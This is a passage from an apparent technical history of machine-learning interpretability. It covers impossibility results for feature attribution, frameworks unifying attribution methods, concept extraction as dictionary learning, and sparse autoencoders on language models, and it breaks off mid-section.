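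Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. Theorem 3.3 states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

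An example with one feature shows why. Let $x=1$ and let the baseline be 0. By completeness, the score is $f(1)-f(0)$, so the model $f(x)=x$ gets a score of 1. Now take a model that follows $3x$ up to $x=1/2$ and $2-x$ after that. It also outputs 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so it gets the same score. But a slight increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The general proof shows that a model can combine any score with any local behaviour. Completeness ties the score to outputs far from $x$, and a flexible model can change those outputs without changing the ones near $x$. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because it covers models that depend on only one of them. Kumar and colleagues had given a single example of a positive score that misleads someone who acts on it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such examples exist at every input if the model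 class is rich enough.

This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about. But it is still a worst-case result, so SHAP may do better than guessing on a typical model.

### From the worst case to real models

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance on simple models such as $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline values average zero and their squares average ¾. The score is then $a/4-1$, which is positive only for $a>4$, while the derivative $2a-1$ is positive for $a>½$. The score has the wrong sign whenever $a$ is between ½ and 4, about 31% of the time. The paper puts the error rate for models of this kind between 25% and 50%. (The printed proposition omits the condition that the baseline averages zero, but it is needed. If every baseline value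 is 0.9, the error rate is only about 1%.)

They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They explained 20 test inputs per network, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they provide little evidence about whether a heatmap can identify an important region.

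The test of whether to raise or lower a feature was also stricter on SHAP and integrated gradients than it needed to be, because it used only the score. For a linear model, the score is $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, so its sign depends on whether the feature is above or below the baseline. A user who knows this can divide the score by $x_j-x'_j$ to recover the sign of $w_j$ exactly. If values fall equally often on either side of the baseline, the score alone predicts the right direction no better than guessing, even for a linear model. This probably partly explains why integrated gradients generally did better with the minimum feature values as a baseline than with the averages. No feature can be below its minimum, so the score of a linear model then always has the sign of $w_j$.

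The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every rule for interpreting the scores at a given $x$. Like the theorem, the experiments give reason to doubt common practice, but they don't show how much information the scores contain.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the question directly by running the model on many altered inputs. This requires a precise question but no attribution theory. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten pixels of a watermark matter, detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together.

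### When an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues present the gradient as more reliable than SHAP for judging whether small changes to the input matter. This is true only if one can choose the size of the change to suit the model. The functions 0 and $cx^2$ both have zero gradient at $x=0$, but over any fixed distance from that point, $cx^2$ can change by any amount, depending on $c$.

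Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat this as one case of a broader problem. Suppose a user knows that $f$ belongs to a class of functions $\mathcal F$ and learns its output at $x_0$. The remaining candidates are

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}.$$

An explanation narrows these to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also have received that explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if, for large enough random samples of inputs, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ has a positive probability of allowing fewer combinations of outputs on the sample than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$.

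A gradient is informative for linear functions because, together with the output at $x_0$, it determines the whole function. If we allow tiny wiggles on top of the linear function, the gradient becomes uninformative, because we can give any candidate function the required slope at $x_0$ by adding a bump so narrow that it misses every point in the sample.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
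|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients | Functions whose gradients are bounded and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP (marginal) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule that most covered cases follow | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule without exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different label | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
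| Nearest input with a different label | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from $x_0$. But marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can match any outputs on a finite sample using leaves small enough to avoid all those points. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it cannot do this once the sample is large enough.

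SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. It gives each tree's output at $x_0$ minus that tree's average, which doesn't show what the tree would output at a slightly different value. Explaining more cases does not solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

An earlier version of the paper measured informativeness by how well the remaining functions could fit random labels. The current definition counts more explanations as informative, which makes the negative results stronger. But it only covers what a user can rule out with certainty. An explanation might make some models much less likely without excluding them, and Günther and colleagues leave this probabilistic reasoning to future work. The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative even if it excludes only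 a few functions in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they accept uninformative explanations as heuristics for debugging or exploring data.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. Such data often allow many equally accurate models that rely on different features, which is called the Rashomon property. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical, and a model can rely on either one depending on the training run. A faithful ranking puts the feature that the model relies on first, so the order can change when we retrain. A ranking that has to put one of the two first therefore cannot be both faithful and stable across retraining. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

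The paper also classifies every achievable compromise into two families. This helps in choosing among compromises, but the impossibility result does not depend on any scheme that unifies attribution methods. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper calculates that the attributions of features with correlation $\rho$ can differ by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5 at $\rho=0.9$. A Lean proof derives this formula from the paper's assumptions, but experiments led to a corrected version, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$.

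### Dividing a model into separate and joint effects

Other researchers looked for a common form in how methods divide up effects. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, wrote fourteen methods in terms of a Taylor expansion, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of its inputs. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, developed this into a general formula:

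$$a_i=\sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j)+\sum_{|S|>1}w_{i,S}\,J(S).$$

Here $\psi(j)$ collects all the terms that involve only feature $j$, and $J(S)$ collects the terms that involve exactly the features in $S$. The weights determine how much of each effect goes to feature $i$.

The formula explains the difference between two results from the dispute over Shapley values. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives $(170,46)$ and integrated gradients gives $(180,36)$. The expansion is

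$$x_1^3+3x_1^2x_2+3x_1x_2^2+x_2^3=125+75+15+1.$$

Both methods give 125 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The Shapley value splits the two middle terms equally, so $x_1$ gets $125+37.5+7.5=170$. Integrated gradients splits them in proportion to the powers, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of 75 and one third of 15, for a total of $125+50+5=180$. Anyone choosing between the methods can now ask whether a feature should get more credit for a joint effect when it appears at a higher power.

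Deng and colleagues also proved that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend, a measure from game theory of what a group achieves beyond what its smaller subgroups achieve. For the sickness score from the SHAP paper, the dividend of the two symptoms is −8, which is their interaction.

The paper evaluates methods by three principles. A feature should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction should be credited only to the features involved, and the method should distribute the whole interaction among them without counting any part twice. Occlusion gives the full interaction to every feature involved, and Deep Taylor Decomposition can credit a feature with interactions it isn't part of. The Shapley value and integrated gradients satisfy all three principles, so the principles do not help us choose between them. They mostly restate completeness and the rule against crediting irrelevant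 features. The 2021 version used different principles, including low approximation error and an unbiased baseline, and found that methods satisfying more of them performed better on MNIST and ImageNet.

Deng and colleagues argue that a system covering more methods is more likely to capture what matters, and note that earlier frameworks covered only four to six. But some of their fourteen methods do not really fit. The expansion takes derivatives at the baseline, while Gradient × Input takes them at the input. For the function $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the first-order terms are zero, but Gradient × Input gives each feature 1.

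The paper also assigns Deep SHAP the same weights as the Shapley value. These weights cannot be correct for a whole network, because Deep SHAP's scores for a product of three features depend on which two the network multiplies first. At best, the formula describes a single step between layers.

### Decomposition without derivatives

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, worked with the same idea of separate and joint effects but without a Taylor expansion. They write a model as a sum of functions, one for each set of features, and show that every valid decomposition of this kind corresponds to a way of removing features. With removal to a baseline, its parts are the same independent and joint effects as in the Taylor framework. The sickness score, for example, becomes

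$$5z_1+5z_2-8z_1z_2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the patient has symptom $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Gevaert and Saeys formalized the three choices in Covert and colleagues' framework and extended it to scores for groups of features. They proved that every removal-based attribution method amounts to applying a rule from cooperative game theory to a suitable game, which they called surprising because some of the methods were designed without game theory in mind.

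The result is less surprising given how broad their definition of such a rule is. Once every set of features has a number, almost any weighted combination of those numbers qualifies. One of their examples gives each player the average worth of all the groups that include that player. In a three-player game worth 8 in total, the players get 4.25, 5 and 6, which sum to 15.25.

The framework is more useful for determining what a method guarantees. SHAP's axioms can hold for the value function but fail for the model, so Gevaert and Saeys state axioms about the model itself. They then identify conditions on the decomposition and the summary that guarantee these axioms. They also use the framework to develop faster approximations of existing methods. Both uses go beyond a change of notation, because a researcher can prove a property once for a whole group of methods.

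It is also possible to decompose a value function by frequency, as engineers do with signals. If $s_i$ is 1 when a symptom is present and −1 when it is absent, the sickness score becomes

$$3+½s_1+½s_2-2s_1s_2.$$

The coefficient of each $s_i$ is half that symptom's Banzhaf value, which is 1 here, and this relation holds for every value function. If only a few coefficients are large, we can estimate them without running the model on every set of features. But the interaction is now −2 instead of −8, although the four possible scores are the same. The size of an interaction therefore depends partly on how we decompose the model.

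### Different frameworks, different families

The frameworks disagree about which methods belong together. This table shows which methods their inventors included.

| Method | SHAP's additive class | Modified chain rule | Local approximation | Taylor terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | | Yes | |
| Shapley values | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| ε-LRP | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
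| Integrated gradients | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | | | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | | | | Yes |

Some of this variety is harmless. SHAP's additive class includes DeepLIFT because DeepLIFT's scores sum to a difference in output, while the local approximation framework excludes it because those scores depend on how the network computes the function. These classifications are compatible because they rest on different properties, and a user may care about either one. The Taylor expansion is useful for comparing integrated gradients with Shapley values, and neighbourhoods are useful for predicting which explanation will score better on a given test.

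However, the local approximation framework excludes DeepLIFT, while the Taylor framework includes it. If DeepLIFT's scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function, no fixed weighting of that function's Taylor terms can reproduce them, because both networks have the same terms. The local approximation framework is right to exclude DeepLIFT, and the Taylor framework can include it only by applying the formula separately at each layer.

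A bigger concern is that methods fit these frameworks too easily. With a suitable loss, any list of scores is the best approximation to something, and if the weights can change with the model, almost any list is a weighted sum of Taylor terms. Having several frameworks is therefore healthy when their inventors keep the rules strict enough to exclude some methods and derive results from those that remain, but a bad sign when they adjust the rules to admit one more method. Most of these frameworks involve some of both, and none has yet led to a new attribution method as influential as Kernel SHAP.

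The theorems about limits have depended less on these frameworks. Bilodeau and colleagues needed only completeness and their version of linearity, and Günther and colleagues proved their results separately for each kind of explanation. But SHAP's popularity helped make completeness a standard property, which is partly why a theorem about complete methods matters to so many users.

By July 2026, researchers had not settled on a single framework. The taxonomy that Sarpong and Commey published that month treats its five choices, such as the baseline and the value function, as assumptions that authors should report rather than steps toward one correct method. All five concern the explanation, but the results on informativeness are a reason to report properties of the model too, such as the depth of its trees or how fast its output can change. This matters because the same scores can rule out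 many possibilities for a simple model and none for a complex one.

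## 1996–2023: Concept extraction and sparse autoencoders become dictionary learning

The frameworks described so far explain an output in terms of inputs chosen in advance, such as pixels, words or the columns of a table. A heatmap over a photograph can show which region influenced a classifier, but not what about that region mattered. From about 2018, computer vision researchers tried to find out by breaking down the numbers inside the network into concepts such as "wheel" or "fur". Language model researchers began similar work a few years later. Both groups were working on a problem that neuroscientists had studied since the 1990s.

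### Rebuilding data from a dictionary

Suppose a network layer has $p$ units. Each input produces $p$ numbers there, its activation vector, and $n$ inputs produce a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows. Dictionary learning looks for two other matrices whose product is close to $A$:

$$A\approx UV^{\mathsf T}.$$

The $k$ columns of $V$ are the dictionary, and each is a direction in activation space. Each row of $U$ is a code listing how much of each dictionary vector to add to rebuild one input's activations. The usual aim is to minimise $\|A-UV^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2$, the squared error summed over all entries, while keeping the codes sparse (mostly zeros). A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more vectors than the data has dimensions ($k>p$).

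In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied this idea, which they called sparse coding, to small patches of natural photographs. They looked for a dictionary that could rebuild any patch from a few entries. The entries looked like short edges at different positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to, although Olshausen and Field had not built edges into the objective. A year later they published a version with an overcomplete dictionary.

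Researchers began applying the technique to language in the 2010s, according to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They started with word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words. Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to split these vectors into simpler parts. Arora and colleagues did the same and could recover the separate senses of an ambiguous word. Subramanian and colleagues split the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network. In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the internal activations of a transformer.

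### Finding concepts in image classifiers

Vision researchers took a different approach. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) begins its history of supervised methods in 2017, when Bau and colleagues matched single filters of image networks to labelled concepts. A year later, Kim and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in activation space. They found the direction for stripes, for example, by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, then taking the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This only works for concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

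ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, removed that requirement. It cuts images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network, and groups the activations with K-means clustering. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation in a method called ICE.

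*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also factorised activations, but used crops of images. ACE had filled the area around each segment with a fixed value, which could affect the activations. CRAFT also averaged over positions, so grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom counted as one concept. In one test, a network had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which are common in training photographs of shovels because people wear ski pants to clear snow. A heatmap could have marked the astronaut's legs without showing that the network was treating them as ski pants.

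Schwalbe sorted more than thirty concept methods by properties such as whether they need labelled examples. This sorting made the methods easier to compare but did not express them in a single equation.

### The same problem under different constraints

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) wrote every concept extraction method as the minimisation of $\|A-UV^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2$, with a different constraint for each.

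| Method | Constraint | Concept method |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each code contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | ACE |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Dictionary vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular | A variant of ICE |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in $U$ or $V$ | ICE, CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the codes, and few entries are nonzero | |

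A layer with two units shows how the constraints matter. Suppose an image of only eyes has activations $(2,0)$, an image of only a mouth has $(0,2)$, and an image of both has $(2,2)$. We allow two dictionary vectors.

| Method | Dictionary vectors | Codes for the three images | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,1)$ | 2 |
| PCA | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, $(\sqrt2,-\sqrt2)$, $(2\sqrt2,0)$ | 0 |
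| NMF | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(2,2)$ | 0 |

K-means must put the third image in a single cluster, so at best it groups it with one of the other two, here the mouth. The centre $(1,2)$ then misses both images by 1, for a total squared error of 2. PCA rebuilds all three images exactly, but its first vector represents "eyes and mouth" and its second "eyes minus mouth", so the image of a mouth contains a negative amount of the second concept. NMF cannot subtract, and it recovers the two separate concepts.

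Whether NMF succeeds depends on the data. It works here because each concept appears alone in one image. If the activations were $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$, then $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ would be as good a dictionary as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, since both pairs are non-negative and rebuild all three activations exactly.

The unified formula also leaves out one of PCA's rules. In the example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, have length 1 and give zero error, so they satisfy the formula's constraint for PCA too. But PCA also requires the first vector to capture as much of the data as possible, and the second to capture as much as possible of the rest. Without that rule, the formula determines the space that the dictionary vectors span but not the vectors themselves, which are what people interpret as concepts.

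### How much of this was known

These inclusions are reformulations. K-means becomes a matrix factorisation once we write each cluster assignment as a row with a single 1. The ICE preprint, *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), had already described K-means this way. It compared several factorisation methods within one framework, using computational measures and experiments with people, and NMF did best on fidelity to the model and on interpretability. Fel and colleagues' CRAFT paper had described NMF as learning a dictionary of concept vectors.

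Ding and colleagues connected NMF to clustering in 2005. Fel and colleagues cite this result but misstate it, writing that NMF becomes equivalent to K-means if the dictionary vectors are perpendicular. In the example above, the NMF vectors are perpendicular, yet the error is 0 for NMF and 2 for K-means. The condition should apply to the codes instead, because if the columns of $U$ are non-negative and perpendicular, no image can use more than one concept. This version of NMF is still slightly looser than K-means, because images in the same cluster can have codes of different sizes, which lowers the error in the example from 2 to about 1.53.

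The common formula for concept extraction was therefore mostly a restatement. The 2023 paper contributed more in the second half of its framework, which concerns how much each concept matters.

### Concept importance as attribution

A concept can help to rebuild a layer's activations without affecting the prediction. Grass, for instance, appears in many photographs of St Bernards, but a network may not need it to recognise the breed. To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues split the network at the chosen layer. If $g$ is the part after the split, the output for a code $u$ is

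$$y=g(uV^{\mathsf T}).$$

Any attribution method that scores pixels for a heatmap can score the entries of $u$ instead. ACE and ICE had used the plain gradient with respect to a code. CRAFT had used Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output involves a given concept when one randomly scales the codes. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more attribution methods to score concepts: Gradient × Input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, occlusion, RISE and HSIC, which measures statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the output.

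They also adapted three tests to concepts: deletion, insertion and a correlation test much like Sensitivity-$n$. In each, removing a concept means setting its code to zero.

For the last layer before the output, they proved that four methods get the best possible result on all three tests. The proof is short because the output there is a linear function of the codes,

$$y=b+\sum_i u_ic_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the effect of one unit of concept $i$. Removing concept $i$ always lowers the output by $u_ic_i$. Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give exactly this score, as they do for any linear model with a zero baseline. RISE gives half of it plus a constant, which does not change the ranking. The fastest way to lower a sum is to remove its largest terms first, so all four methods must be optimal for deletion. (The paper's appendix gives integrated gradients half its correct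 score, which would violate completeness, but the theorems survive because halving every score affects neither the ranking nor the correlations.)

The theorem also helps identify methods to avoid in this layer. The gradient that ACE and ICE rely on gives concept $i$ a score of $c_i$ regardless of how much of the concept is present, so it can rank the concepts wrongly. VarGrad is worse. It measures how much the gradient varies, and the gradient of a linear function is constant, so it gives every concept a score of zero. On pixels, however, VarGrad was one of the two methods that did well on ROAR. By my calculation, Sobol indices rank concepts by the square of $u_ic_i$, so they agree with the optimal ranking unless some concepts lower the output.

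The theorem's guarantee covers only tests that remove concepts by setting their codes to zero, and only the network's response to the rebuilt activations $uV^{\mathsf T}$, not the original ones. If the dictionary misses something important, its importance isn't attributed to any concept.

### What the common form made measurable

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The results for ResNet50, one of the classifiers, were typical. Lower numbers are better in every column except the share of zeros.

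| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in codes | Instability | Difference in distribution | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The results in the first two columns mostly follow from the constraints. PCA has the lowest possible error for a given number of vectors, by a theorem from 1936, and K-means allows only one nonzero entry per code. The instability column is more informative. It measures how much the extracted concepts change between different subsets of the images, and PCA's changed far more than the others'. If a different sample produces different concepts, a user has little reason to trust either set.

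Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise. That seems reasonable for image classifiers, though the choice depends on how much weight each column gets. The sparse autoencoder, the fourth method in their formula, appears in a figure of example concepts but not in this comparison. They repeated the measurements at different depths of ResNet50. Both extraction and importance scores improved toward the last layer, which earlier researchers had usually chosen without giving a reason.

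The attribution view also made it possible to score a concept's importance for each image, whereas earlier concept methods scored it for a whole class. Fel and colleagues used these scores to group images by their most important concept. For the class "lemon", this was the texture of the peel in 90% of the images. When it was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. The scores also suggested that the classifier had mistaken an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

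They published such graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a website. Fel's later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), combined the extracted concepts with a method for generating images of them. These additions were useful, but they came from treating codes as inputs to an attribution method and did not depend on K-means and NMF being one problem.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers usually extracted a small number of concepts for each class from image classifiers. They wanted far more from language models because of a hypothesis about how networks store information.

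Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. In a small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

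*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in small networks. The researchers trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

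The geometry of the pentagon explains why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and we can read each feature by projecting the stored point onto its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1, its neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes every false reading. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, their readings are only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.62, so the network gets this case badly wrong. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, however, two or more are active in only about 8% of cases, so storing all five can be worth the occasional mistake.

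Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that superposition "isn't a novel idea". Earlier interpretability researchers had speculated about it, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of compressed sensing, in which a sparse list of numbers is recovered from fewer measurements. Their contribution was to show that trained networks can use superposition and to study when it happens. They cautioned that it was unclear how far the results would apply to real models.

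If superposition occurs in a language model, each activation vector is a sparse sum of directions from an overcomplete set, and finding those directions is a dictionary learning problem.

### A small network that learns the codes

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a network with one hidden layer. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $c$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat x$:

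$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat x=M^{\mathsf T}c.$$

The rows of $M$ are the dictionary vectors. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\alpha\|c\|_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the sum of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The rows of $M$ must have length 1, because otherwise doubling the dictionary vectors and halving the codes would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

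Classic sparse coding has no encoder and instead searches for the best code for each new data point. If we add a third dictionary vector, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, to the earlier example of three images, the activations $(2,2)$ have many exact codes. One uses 2 of each original vector, for a penalty of $4\alpha$. Another uses $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ of the new vector alone, and a search would choose this code because its penalty is only $2.83\alpha$.

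The encoder above cannot make that choice. Its entry for "eyes" depends only on the first activation, which is 2 for both $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$, so the entry is the same for both images. An encoder with its own weights can give them different entries. With the weights $(1,-1)$, for example, the entry is 2 for the first image and 0 for the third. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used separate weights for the encoder and decoder. Cunningham and colleagues found that separate weights also kept more features alive in the model's neuron layers (MLP layers).

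A drawback of sparsity is that it can favour a separate vector for a common combination of concepts. In the example, the sparsest code represents the third image with a new concept, "eyes and mouth together", instead of the two concepts we started with.

### The first dictionaries for language models

Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mostly used the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. Training on 5 to 50 million activation vectors took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

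Each feature received an interpretability score. GPT-4 described the feature from passages that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the learned features scored much higher than single coordinates, random directions, or directions found by PCA or independent component analysis (ICA), an older method. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Scores also varied a lot between features, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary.

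A second experiment tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Cunningham and colleagues changed the name in the input, then copied features from the changed run into the original run until the predictions matched. This took fewer sparse features than PCA components. The advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without the sparsity penalty.

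The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with their reconstruction, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40. They also found that dictionaries smaller than the layer scored about as well on interpretability as overcomplete ones. The high scores are therefore weak evidence for superposition, since they don't require more features than dimensions.

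Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler model, with one layer of 512 neurons, in more depth. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They mostly analysed a dictionary with 4,096 features, 168 of which never activated. One author rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with scores above 8 counting as quite interpretable.

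One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the feature is active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce Arabic script. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the feature than a good description would be, because the autoencoder is trained only on the model's activations, not its output. If the feature reflected only patterns in the data, there would be no reason for it to affect the output in the expected way.

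Bricken and colleagues also looked for the same features in a second model, trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They then trained a dictionary on a model with shuffled weights, and most of its features either responded to single tokens or were ones they could not interpret. The structure therefore came at least partly from what the model had learned.

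Larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for. Splitting also makes it hard to say how many features a model has. Cunningham and colleagues saw a related problem. When they varied $\alpha$, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly and no value stood out as the right one, which they took as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

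The reconstruction from the 4,096-feature dictionary kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the one from the largest dictionary kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against treating these figures as the share of the model they had explained, because explaining the rest might require a very large number of rare features.

### What sparse autoencoders inherited

Neither group presented the mathematics as new. Bricken and colleagues wrote that their decomposition "is not new" and called the underlying problem "mathematically identical" to dictionary learning. They took the sparse, overcomplete dictionary from sparse coding, where Olshausen and Field had also used a penalty to keep the codes sparse.

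The main technical change from the 1996 work was the encoder, which computes a code in one pass instead of searching for it. This made it practical to use billions of activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues, who tried several classic methods before choosing the autoencoder, also argued that a powerful search might find features in the activations that the model itself cannot use. An encoder is about as simple as a layer of the model, so the model can plausibly use whatever the encoder can extract. This argument is sensible, but it does not show that the model does use those features.

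The encoder also predated 2023. Makhzani and Frey had published a sparse autoencoder about a decade earlier, and Subramanian and colleagues had trained one on word vectors. Sharkey and colleagues were the first of this group to apply one to a transformer, in an interim report that Bricken and colleagues credit for its focus on the method. The main contribution of the two 2023 papers was to apply sparse autoencoders to language models on a larger scale, with experiments that changed features and measured the effect on the output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes the same kind of encoder and decoder.

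The older field also gave researchers a reason for optimism. Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a penalty on the sum of the codes can recover the true features behind a dataset. These results assume that the data is a sparse combination of fixed directions, which nobody had established for language models in 2023. Whether the learned features are the right ones became a central question for later research, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys.

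## 2024–2026: Testing what the dictionary-learning view predicts

The field of dictionary learning has decades of theorems about when an algorithm can and can't recover a dictionary. If describing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as dictionary learning is more than relabelling, those theorems should predict how SAEs behave, including how they fail. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested several such predictions.

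Researchers also asked whether autoencoders reveal how language models work. This is a separate question because a theory could explain exactly why an autoencoder learns certain vectors even if the language model doesn't use them.

### The shape each encoder assumes

Most autoencoders share a training goal and differ mainly in the encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, described the common encoders in one form. The encoder first computes a list of numbers $v=Wx+b$ from the activations $x$, then replaces it with the nearest code in a set $\mathcal S$ of allowed codes:

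$$c=\arg\min_{\pi\in\mathcal S}\|\pi-v\|_2^2.$$

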